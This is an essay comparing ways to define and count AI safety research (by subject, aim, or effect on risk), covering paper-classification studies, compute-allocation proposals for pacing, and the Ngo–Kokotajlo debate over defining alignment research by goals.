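# What counts as AI safety research: classifying work by subject, by aim or by effect on risk

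## Three ways to decide what counts as safety research

AI safety research usually means work on reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems do or might do. It includes methods for making a model behave as its developers intend (alignment), attempts to understand a model's internal computations (interpretability), and tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. People in the field contrast it with capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. AI companies and funders routinely sort work into these two categories, but they have no agreed rule for doing so. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo called the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "a fairly confused one". He thinks alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, and that the confusion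 arises when people use the words to classify research.

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable yet built, because its researchers want to study alignment in a system that strong. The training run takes months and uses most of the project's computing budget. The researchers then run experiments that need much less computing, looking for deceptive behaviour and testing ways to supervise the model, and publish what they find.

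If we classify the project by subject, it splits in two, because the experiments are about alignment and the training run is about building a stronger model. If we classify it by purpose, the whole project is safety research, including the training run. If we classify it by consequences, the answer depends on things nobody knows at the start, such as how much the experiments will teach, how much the training run will help this company and its rivals build stronger models, and what the company will do with the model afterwards. It's quite possible that the project raises risk overall, and it would then count as capabilities research despite its purpose.

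### The three criteria

Here "safety research" means research labelled as reducing harm from AI systems, which leaves open what should earn the label. There are three candidate rules:

- Under the *topic criterion*, work is safety research if its subject is on an agreed list or fits an agreed description.
- Under the *intent criterion*, work is safety research if the people doing it aim to reduce harm or risk from AI.
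- Under the *differential-impact criterion*, work is safety research if it reduces risk more than its contribution to capability increases it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, defines safety research by subject. It describes safety research as research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few adverse side effects in real-world conditions, and it used that description to develop a classifier. A classifier working from a paper's text has to go by what the paper is about, even though "focused on" sounds a little like a purpose.

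*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives the clearest statement of the second kind of rule, which classifies work by its aim. It defines the field as all and only the research projects that aim to prevent or reduce the harm done by building and deploying AI systems. This includes projects that have that aim but turn out to be useless, and excludes projects without it, however much good they do by accident.

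The differential-impact criterion classifies work as safety research if the work removes more risk than it adds by advancing capability, with both measured against what would have happened had nobody done it. When work done for safety also advances general capability, that advance is called a *capabilities externality*, and the extra risk it brings counts against the work. This rule has some odd results. A careful alignment paper that nobody reads fails to qualify because it neither removes nor adds risk. A project that speeds up the whole industry does qualify if it removes more risk than it adds.

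Written definitions sometimes mix the three approaches. Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, lists kinds of research with examples, so in form it is a definition by topic. But one example is specifying properties of AI systems that significantly raise or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects), together with ways to measure them. To decide whether a paper fits, a reader has to judge which properties matter for risk, which is already part of judging effects. Another example is arguing that an existing set of safety problems is misguided. A paper arguing that a popular line of safety work is useless can therefore count as safety research. That seems right, and a rule that required support for the field's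 current agenda would exclude such a paper.

Some AI work is neither safety research nor capabilities research. Software that reads one hospital's X-rays slightly better than last year's version, for example, may contribute nothing to either safety research or general capability. There is a lot of such work, and anyone who reports a ratio of safety work to capabilities work has to decide how to classify it.

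### Which harms count is a separate choice

Much of the public argument about what AI safety means is over which harms it covers, a separate question from whether to classify work by subject, aim or effect. The Future of Life Institute's definition covers existential catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to include bias, breaches of privacy and economic harms alongside terrorism and the loss of control over autonomous systems. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older discipline of safety science, which counts harms to human health, property and the environment. They argue that in AI the meaning of "safety" has since spread outwards, to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards, to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing.

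Choosing which harms to cover doesn't settle which criterion to use. A funder could apply the intent criterion to extinction alone, or the topic criterion with algorithmic bias on the list. A project meant to stop a hiring system from discriminating has a safety aim only if discrimination is one of the harms covered, so two people can agree on the criterion and still label the project differently. The differential-impact criterion, though, can't be applied until the range of harms is fixed, because "reduces risk" has no definite meaning unless the risk is specified.

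### What depends on the label

The definition of safety research most obviously affects grants. A funder with money set aside for safety has to turn some applicants away, and its rule for choosing will influence what people propose next. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to the slower, less visible effects of a field's boundary on what its members read, whom they work with, and whom politicians and the public treat as experts. A researcher on algorithmic bias who falls outside the boundary may be left out of discussions of AI policy as well as losing a grant.

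Whether safety research appears to be a neglected part of AI or a fast-growing one also depends partly on who counts it and by what rule. The definition of safety also affects how much a company commits to when it pledges a share of its staff or computing to safety.

In 2026 the label "safety research" gained a possible legal use. Several proposals for pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capability advances) would control how companies use their computing power, or compute. In August AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a legal minimum share of compute for safety research, with 25% as an example. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, then argued that companies should first report how they divide their compute among AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers, with auditors checking the reports. Dean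 and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move compute out of capabilities work, whose share falls from 66% to 20% in their illustration. Under a scheme like that, a company that mislabelled a training run would be breaching the limit.

Most of these uses give people a reason to want the safety label on their work. But someone arguing that safety is underfunded, for example, benefits from a narrow definition, because it makes the field look smaller.

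### What receives the label

Every classification also needs a unit to label, such as a paper, a project, a person, a team or a single computing job. The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of criterion.

In a version of the frontier-model example with invented numbers, twelve people work on the company's project, three on the training run and nine on the alignment experiments. The training run uses 98% of the chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The team publishes five papers, all about alignment. Judged by topic alone, the project is 100% safety research by papers, 75% by headcount and 2% by compute. All three figures are accurate, so a company that wanted to look good could publish either of the first two without lying.

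The safety share also depends on which total is used. Dean and Larsen give a made-up example of a company's compute disclosure: 64% for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse by customers, and the rest for serving customers or standing idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, the company's safety share is 4% of its total compute, or about 6% of its R&D compute. If the misuse classifiers count too, the share is 8% of the total. But running a classifier is an operating safeguard and probably shouldn't count as research of any kind.

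Some units suit some criteria better than others. Readers can identify a paper's subject from its text, so the topic criterion suits papers. Aims belong to people, so the intent criterion suits a person or a project, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose the project. Effects are harder to assign to any unit because results combine. An interpretability finding might not improve capabilities until another team combines it with a new training method two years later, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting risk between the finding and the method.

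Limits on compute favour using the smallest unit, the workload, which is one logged computing job with its chip-hours and a description of its use. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record an owner for each R&D job, the code and datasets it used, and links to any jobs or AI agents it started. A job's purpose comes from whoever or whatever launched it, which at an AI company may now be another piece of software. The links would let an auditor trace alignment experiments back to the people who wanted them.

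That still wouldn't make the training run safety research under Dean and Larsen's scheme. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. This is much stricter than the differential-impact criterion, because it depends on *C* and not *B*. It also closes a loophole in classifying larger units of work, where a company attaches an expensive training run to a safety project and labels the whole bundle safety research.

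### Before the results and after them

The differential-impact criterion can give a funder and a historian different answers about the same project, and both can be right because they are answering different questions. A funder deciding before the work begins can only compare the *expected* reduction in risk with the *expected* addition to it. A historian looking back decades later can try to compare what actually happened. A project that was reasonably expected to reduce risk overall, but in fact increased it, would meet the criterion in the funder's comparison but not in the historian's.

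"Afterwards" also has no fixed starting date. If the frontier model's training recipe leaks after three years, *C* goes up, and a project that had looked like safety research no longer does.

Classifying by subject or by aim suffers less from this problem but doesn't avoid it. A proposal states a subject, but the subject can change as the work proceeds. For example, a study of how models represent facts can end up as a method for making them learn faster. Aims exist from the start, but people can easily remember them as better than they were. Records of those aims from the time of the work help, because they weren't written later to justify a label.

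Grants, pledges and compute limits require classifying work early, when its effects can only be guessed. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say their classification isn't meant to be a perfect measure of whether an activity will end up improving capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy for that to be feasible. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exclude work that accelerates capabilities.

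### Four tests for a criterion

The work that a criterion labels as safety should, on the whole, reduce risk more than the work it leaves out. The differential-impact criterion is defined in terms of risk reduction, but people can apply it only by using somebody's estimates of *B* and *C*. If those estimates are poor, a crude list of topics might track risk better.

Researchers can test whether independent judges agree by giving several informed people the same projects, keeping them from conferring, and comparing their labels. AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find it hard to label projects, partly because the company knows more about the work and partly because most research will probably be a real mixture of safety and capabilities. More disclosure would help with the first problem but not much with the second. Even when judges agree, their labels may be wrong, because they may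 share a mistaken theory of where the danger lies.

A criterion that people can apply only after the results are known can still be useful for writing history or for checking whether past grants went to the right places, but they can't use it to decide in advance which jobs may run.

*Does the criterion hold up when the person labelling the work gains from the label?* Researchers can easily rewrite an abstract or restate a motive, and a company can choose the more convenient of two plausible estimates. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities compute among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception. It would happen if honest employees each resolved doubtful cases in their employer's favour. A criterion does better on this test if a false label requires someone to change the work itself or forge a record.

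A rule can do well on three of these tests and still be of little use for sorting research. Westover and Sheffield, whose requirements overlap with most of the four, point out that everything an AI company does could be classified as capabilities. Judges would agree on the classification, they could make it in advance, and companies could not game it by relabeling their work. Limiting the total would also slow AI progress. But the rule would not distinguish an alignment experiment from a training run. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on making their systems safer.

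## Definitions by subject matter and the paper counts built on them

Studies that count safety research across thousands of papers mostly rely on the topic criterion. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote its definition for this purpose and added notes on nearly every phrase. The notes settle many borderline cases, and they also bring in aims and effects more than the one-sentence definition suggests.

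"Focused on" means a paper's main subject has to qualify, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The subject must also bear directly on how deployed systems behave. In ETO's example, a paper on methods for making a system follow utilitarian values probably counts, but one arguing that developers should favour utilitarian ethics because it is superior to duty-based ethics probably doesn't. A new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, probably doesn't count either. Better accuracy may make systems more robust, but ETO treats that connection as too indirect.

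The phrase "intended function" brings an aim into the definition, but it is the aim of the people who build or deploy the AI system, not of the paper's authors. Builders often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that they don't intend anything a reasonable third party would condemn. For example, an annotator can assume that the designers of credit-scoring software don't want it to discriminate illegally by race. This works well for ordinary products but less well for systems meant to cause harm. Read literally, the definition could cover research that keeps a censorship system working when users disguise their posts, if the government running it has openly said it wants this.

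"Minimal adverse side effects" again refers to the effects of the AI system, not of the research, so an annotator never has to judge whether the paper itself made anybody safer. ETO counts only the direct results of a deployed system's actions, so it excludes an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government.

ETO's definition of AI safety research ordinarily includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, undesired bias, monitoring, testing in deployment, training for users and developers, and systems that coordinate well with people. It ordinarily leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning, theoretical arguments about what fairness is, research agendas, and studies of safety research, such as ETO's own count of safety papers.

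One of ETO's rules of thumb can separate papers on the same subject. Articles are less likely to qualify if they stress gains on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as critical evidence of their value. ETO presumably wants to exclude capabilities work that mentions safety in passing, and an emphasis on scores is an easy sign to spot. In effect, the rule is a rough proxy for a paper's contribution to capability. But safety researchers report scores too, and the rule could easily exclude a new defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) because its authors stress how many more attacks it stops.

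### Two other lists

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 definition depends much more openly on effects. Technical research counts if it could, "if successful", help reduce existential risk from AI to extremely low levels, so a failed project still counts if its success would have helped. Several of the listed topics are also qualified. Interpretability, for instance, counts "to the extent that" it helps researchers work out whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations it hasn't met before. A reader can tell from an abstract that a paper is about interpretability, but not how far its method will help with this.

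The Institute also names directions, such as stopping self-driving cars from colliding and improving generative models, that don't automatically count but do when researchers pursue them as part of a coherent plan for minimising existential risk. This is a fairly demanding version of the intent criterion, since a good intention alone wouldn't amount to a coherent plan. The same work on generative modelling can therefore be safety research at one organisation and not at another, depending on whether it is part of such a plan, while ETO would probably exclude it at both.

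The nearest thing to an agreed international list comes from Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. The list has four areas:

- assessing risk, including tests of a system and forecasts of its wider impact
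- developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, from specifying what a system is for to verifying that it works as specified
- controlling systems once they are in use, including highly capable ones
- societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that get past the other three

Resilience wasn't an area of its own in the 2025 edition. The writers later made it one because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention wasn't enough. That is a sensible reason to change a list of priorities, but a paper count that used the list as its definition could rise between editions even if researchers' work stayed the same.

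The priorities under resilience include AI tools that help defenders patch software vulnerabilities, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. ETO ordinarily excludes using AI on safety problems that exist independently in other fields, and gives cyber intrusion detection as an example. So an AI tool for patching a power grid's software is a priority in the Singapore document but probably outside the field for ETO, unless one argues that AI-enabled attacks are no longer an independent problem. Screening DNA orders needn't involve AI at all. The document itself is also a borderline case, because the Future of Life Institute counts work that outlines technical problems whose solutions would reduce existential risk, whereas ETO ordinarily doesn't count research agendas.

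The Singapore list also does not try to separate safety from commercial progress. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues observe that worries about reliability and security are holding back adoption of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, so progress is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Applying the differential-impact criterion would require estimating how much faster companies would deploy agents as a result, and whether that matters, whereas putting the topic on a list does not.

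### From a definition to a count

Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology first labelled research articles by hand as safety or not, and ETO refined its definition over several rounds of labelling. It then used *weak supervision*, a technique in which many crude rules do most of the labelling. A rule might mark an article as safety research if a certain keyword appears. ETO kept a rule only if at least 74% of the labels it gave on a development set were correct. It used these rules to label a much larger training set, then trained a classifier on those labels. After testing the classifier on another set, ETO ran it on the English-language AI articles in its corpus, which by ETO's count holds over 280 million scholarly articles of all kinds.

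The 74% floor applies to single rules, so it doesn't measure the finished classifier's accuracy or how many safety articles the rules missed. The rules could also use publication year, which probably helped accuracy because safety articles are concentrated in recent years. But a classifier trained on such labels could exaggerate the growth in safety research when people use it to measure that growth.

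ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312% over the period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO warns that its definition is very broad and that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

Newer figures from ETO imply that safety makes up roughly 3% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation and gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research applying AI to medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles and a safety share of just under 3%. This is not good evidence of a rise from the 2% ETO gave in its first count, for 2017 to 2022. The inputs are heavily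 rounded, and the first count's own figures, about 30,000 safety articles out of about 1.2 million, give 2.5%.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a quite different method in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They wanted to know how often safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together, so they had to find both groups' papers among 102,329 from twelve conferences. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, mostly from surveys of the two fields, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to check each paper's title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic it classified as AI safety or AI ethics.

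On a test set of 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords found about 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The 91% and 80% figures are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers in the test set came from the same surveys as the keywords. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation" alongside "shutdown problem", which makes the false positives less surprising. The language model seems to have removed most of the false positives. Two annotators checked 120 of its decisions, which matched one annotator's judgement on 109 papers and the other's on 113.

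Roytburg and Miller used the model only to decide which papers to keep. They went back to the keywords to divide the remaining 6,442 between the two fields, and labelled a paper "pure" safety if all its matches were safety words. This gave them 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. "Interpretability" was on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so an author's choice between two near-synonyms could determine a paper's label.

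### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers with a language model instead of keywords. The model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and put each paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro then used a second, longer prompt to score how central safety or ethics was to each paper in the safety and ethics classes, and dropped the papers where it was a side note.

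Their narrow definition of safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose it because it dominates AI companies' own safety frameworks. By this definition, safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and overtook ethics.

Silva and Oduro also found 4,317 papers that appeared in both their data and Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 that the earlier study had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27.3% as safety, with 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. Of the papers that the earlier study had classed as ethics, it classed 81.1% the same way. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to safety, but this raises the overlap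 to only about 58%. They think much of the rest uses safety vocabulary in another sense.

Both teams used language models and checked them against human judgement, but they disagreed about nearly three quarters of the papers that one team counted as safety research. The disagreement comes mostly from their definitions, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove it.

Agreement is much better within a single definition. Silva and Oduro reran samples of their data with a second model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics at all. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.46. Most papers passed this step, so two models would often agree by chance. One of the researchers then judged all 131 labels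 on which the models differed and sided with the study's model on 96 of them. This is a decent check, but it can't catch a paper that both models misread, and both followed the same prompt.

The prompt also contains rules for borderline cases, some of which classify a paper by criteria that have little to do with its method. Research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system) counts as reliability if the system is a narrow vision model and as safety if it is a large language model. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.

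Silva and Oduro argue mainly that the field's definition of safety leaves out harm to Black people. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that the rule on social bias could itself produce some of this result, so they also looked at the vocabulary of race-focused papers, regardless of how those papers were classified. Only 3 of 254 described the racial harm in safety terms. The others included studies finding that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English. A list of topics can therefore miss research on harms caused by safety work when that research comes from a neighbouring field with its own vocabulary.

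*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers 55,794 papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences in Silva and Oduro's set, excluding AAAI. It puts safety at 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in the 2026 conferences held so far. The 2025 figure is close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the two studies use nearly the same four classes and models from the same DeepSeek family.

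In the same count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. Most of the growth has come from outside the established safety field. Many more researchers may now work on safety, or researchers who would have done similar work anyway may now describe it as safety because the label has become attractive. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and a count of titles and abstracts can't separate them.

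Some researchers start with institutions rather than a definition of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected every paper from two ethics conferences but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety. For safety, they combined papers from an earlier review with the output of 35 labs and some individual researchers, and excluded papers that didn't focus on safety. They acknowledge that this may bias the selection. The method is reasonable for studying what the safety community writes about, but it can't measure safety's share of AI research, because the number of papers depends largely on which labs are chosen.

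### Counting what companies publish

Lennart Finke tried to compare three AI companies by the same kind of method in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Given only the titles, a language model estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

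The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. He cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and that a post on a company's front page isn't the same kind of thing as an entry in an index of papers. He called the result an accurate measurement of something with a "dubious" connection to what he wanted to know.

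The most informative check came from readers of the version Finke cross-posted to a discussion forum. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't collected. That would make Anthropic's share look too low, and if the company moved posts there over time, the move could explain some of the decline. Another objected that Google DeepMind's share is lowered by the large amount of scientific work it publishes that is unrelated to its language models. A further objection affects all three companies, because AI companies rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, while many still publish their safety work.

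Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capabilities projects. Safety makes up 20% of its projects but 75% of its publications. If the company publishes no capabilities work the following year, safety's share of its publications rises to 100%, even though its research hasn't changed. Greater secrecy about capabilities would therefore look like a growing commitment to safety in a count of its papers.

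### What a topic count is good for

Classifying papers by subject is cheap and repeatable. Silva and Oduro cut the cost of their study by about 81% by running the detailed prompt only on papers that passed the first screen, and a small team can now do work this way that would once have taken a large group of annotators. Anyone with the prompt and the abstracts can rerun the classification, or change a rule and see how the results change. ETO has released its classifier's labels as an overlay for OpenAlex, another research database, so others can use them without rebuilding the system.

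The criterion is much less reliable when researchers gain from the label. For example, researchers who train a chatbot with human feedback could describe the work as making the chatbot more useful or as aligning it with human intentions, and report the same experiments either way. The second description would probably place the paper under alignment training, one of the three largest categories of safety paper in both of the 2026 conference counts. A language model is harder to fool than a keyword list, but it can't detect a use for the method that the abstract leaves out. Reading the full paper would help somewhat. ETO's rule that the main subject must qualify at least stops authors from earning the label with one paragraph on safety.

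Topic counts also don't measure a paper's effect on risk. Each paper adds one to the total, whether it removes a serious danger, does nothing, or gives every AI company a better training method. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but left the score out. It found that language models judged this relevance poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

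Conference studies also miss a large part of safety research because they leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. This could explain why *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, though those subjects are prominent in public arguments about catastrophic risk. A funder who took the low number as evidence that these subjects are neglected might be right, but would need to check the preprints first.

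There is no equivalent source for unpublished research. ETO says it can't know how much military and commercial research goes unpublished, or how including it would change its figures. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* adds that companies would argue they build safety into their ordinary work, in which case much of their safety work would produce no separate paper. Outsiders can't check this from publications and would need information about staff, computing and projects inside the companies.

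## The argument for classifying research by its aim

Two teams can run the same experiments, one to prevent harm and the other to build a better product. A classifier that reads abstracts gives their work the same label, but classifying by aim can separate them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research as projects that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they defend that definition by asking what we want a definition to do.

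Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. They ask what purposes a term ought to serve and revise it to serve them better, instead of reporting how people use it. Fearnley and Habli, by contrast, trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened but don't argue whether that is progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini need conceptual engineering because they think usage is inconsistent. Many safety researchers would accept their definition if asked, but in practice sort work by a narrower one.

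They want a definition to explain what makes the field's central research programmes parts of one field, and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. It would reduce harm indirectly, because a field's boundary influences research priorities and policy.

### How the definition does on each purpose

Safety research includes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. It also includes technical work on anomaly detection, which identifies inputs outside the range a system was built for. The two have almost no methods in common, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini group them together because both aim to prevent harm from AI.

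They compare their definition with two rivals. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, which would arbitrarily exclude a lot of work on current models. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude the arguments about power-seeking. They add that any broader definition would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and they find it difficult to see what would unify such a field.

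This is a better argument for counting many kinds of harm than for preferring aims to effects. The first rival is also a definition by aim, with a shorter list of harms, and the second adds a restriction on method, so neither replaces aims with effects. A definition by effect wouldn't simply be broader, since it would exclude well-meant projects that achieve nothing, and it would have a unifying feature of its own. There is still some support for using aims, because a trial of a cancer drug that turns out not to work is still cancer research, and most people would find it strange to reclassify it once the results came in.

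Classifying research by its aim also draws distinctions that a list of topics can't. Research on algorithmic recourse aims to give people explanations of automated decisions that went against them, and sometimes a way to challenge those decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say this needn't be safety research, because its purpose may be to give people an explanation they are owed. They do count most mechanistic interpretability as safety research, because researchers could use its explanations of a model's internal computations to change how the model behaves. They exclude work on whether the power that AI gives people is legitimate, and work that tries to promote human flourishing, such as designing new forms of political representation.

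On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each definition. In the community that uses their own definition, people prioritise projects by how much they expect each one to help reduce harm. Another community does this only for projects about future catastrophes, and the third only for projects that use engineering methods. These last two would automatically give low priority to some projects that would have done a lot of good.

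I don't think this can be credited to the aim. A community that ranks projects by expected harm reduction will probably reduce harm quite well however it defines its membership. Classifying by aim only determines which projects get ranked, and it can exclude good ones. If a project has no safety aim but would probably make dangerous models much easier to detect, a funder who considers only safety research will never compare it with the others. A defender could reply that such projects are rare, because people seldom reduce a harm much without trying to. That is an empirical claim, and it is one of the main points in Ngo and Kokotajlo's discussion.

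Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that, under the catastrophic-risk definition, two papers could report similar experiments but only one might qualify, because it presents its results as relevant to future systems. The label would then favor researchers who already accept a particular view of the danger. The objection partly applies to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition, since two papers with the same experiments can still differ in whether the researchers aim to reduce harm. The problem is milder because nobody has to accept a forecast about superhuman AI to qualify, but this also makes it easier for researchers to qualify by adding a sentence to the introduction.

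### Kokotajlo's definition by research goals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, proposed a similar rule in the discussion of Ngo's post. Under his definition, you are doing alignment research if your goals are primarily to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research if they are primarily to make AIs more capable.

Ngo had rejected sorting individual pieces of research by their impact, and instead sorted them by two features of the work itself. The first is whether the work concerns a model's average behaviour or its worst behaviour. The second is whether it is engineering, a study of behaviour or a study of the model's internal cognition. These features form a table, with scaling up models in one corner and agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed agents) in the opposite corner. He calls research near the first corner capabilities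 research and research near the second alignment research, though he concedes that the exact placement of each subfield is subjective.

Kokotajlo thinks motives are easier to judge and less subjective, because people usually say what theirs are. Researchers can also judge their own motives much more easily than the long-run impact of their work or its place in Ngo's table.

He also wanted to use the definition to persuade people to change what they work on. He thinks it very important that people working out how to design a training run that produces AGI (artificial general intelligence) switch to asking whether the resulting system would be aligned, and how to improve the odds. He cares much less about which kind of alignment research they choose. A definition by goals works well for this purpose because researchers apply the label to themselves. They know their own goals best and, if they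 are sincerely asking for advice, have little reason to lie about them.

### Ngo's objections and Kokotajlo's replies

Ngo first asked about a researcher whose goal is to understand how neural networks work. That goal isn't primarily about making AIs aligned. Safety researchers tend to expect interpretability to help alignment more than capabilities, but many of the people working on it aren't doing it for that reason. Similarly, many agent foundations researchers mainly want to understand how agency works.

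Kokotajlo accepted this. He replied that someone purely interested in how networks work is doing basic science rather than alignment or capabilities research. He would still prefer that they switch to alignment, though less strongly than if they were working on capabilities. I think this answer is coherent but has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to count safety research, since much interpretability work would no longer be included.

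Ngo's second case was a frontier training run done for the sake of alignment, which would count as alignment research under Kokotajlo's definition. Ngo would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team sees its work this way.

Kokotajlo could avoid this result by looking only at the immediate goal. The immediate goal of someone designing the training run is to make a model more capable, which is the work he wants people to leave. But the immediate goal of most interpretability research is to understand a model, so this test would classify it as basic science even when the researcher cares a great deal about safety. Looking at the ultimate goal instead would count the interpretability research as safety work, but it would also count the training run. A definition based on goals needs a rule for how far ahead to look, and "primarily" doesn't provide one.

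Ngo's third objection is that Kokotajlo's definition would require you to investigate an unfamiliar author before you could classify their paper. He thinks Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, yet under this definition you could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Even with Olah, who he is confident cares about alignment, Ngo can't tell whether the motivation is 10% curiosity and 90% alignment, the reverse, or something in between, and he doubts that the ratio is a meaningful thing to measure.

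Harding and Kirk-Giannini can avoid the ratio because they allow one project to serve several purposes and belong to several fields. Someone with a real but secondary safety aim could still be doing safety research. This works for describing a field, but less well for financial accounts. A company that spends $10 million on a project with two aims could report the full amount as safety research and again as product development.

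Finally, Ngo worries about institutions using the definition. People who expressed the right beliefs would get the alignment grants, workshop invitations, career coaching and mentorship. He thinks a community that admits people by their beliefs or motives becomes factional and gets worse at finding the truth. He thinks scientists should judge the research itself, partly because breakthroughs have often come from people whom established scientists disliked.

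Kokotajlo agreed that nobody should hand out grants on this basis. He said grantmakers should ask whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment, whatever the researcher's intentions. That answers the objection, but it means the label no longer guides funding decisions, which is one of its main uses. To decide whether a proposal seems useful, a grantmaker has to estimate its effects in advance, so Kokotajlo's definition by goals serves mainly as advice to researchers.

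Much of this debate stems from a disagreement about where good research comes from. Ngo thinks intrinsic interest in a subject is one of the best predictors of important breakthroughs, citing Darwin and Newton. He would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. Another participant would hire the person who cares about AI going well, and pointed to Sam Marks's work on making interpretability techniques useful. The participant also noted that Marks's work builds on research by people who weren't reasoning backwards from a practical goal.

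None of this is strong evidence. Darwin and Newton are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and we rarely hear about equally curious people who found nothing. But if Ngo is even partly right, a field that admits people by their aims will turn away some of the researchers it most needs.

### Three things called intent

Kokotajlo's definition refers to research goals, but his defence of it refers to motivations. These can differ, and an organisation may fund the work for another reason. It helps to separate a researcher's *private motive*, the *stated goal* of the project, and the *organisational purpose*, meaning why an organisation funds the work and what it uses the results for. For example, a researcher might join a project because they find neural networks fascinating. The project's stated goal might be to detect hidden objectives in models, while the company running it wants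 the detector mainly to make its product more reliable.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are closest to the second sense. They apply their definition to projects, and when they survey the field, they ask how each line of research could help prevent harm, not what motivated the researchers. This reading of goals is generous, because a reader can often find a use for the research that the researchers never mentioned.

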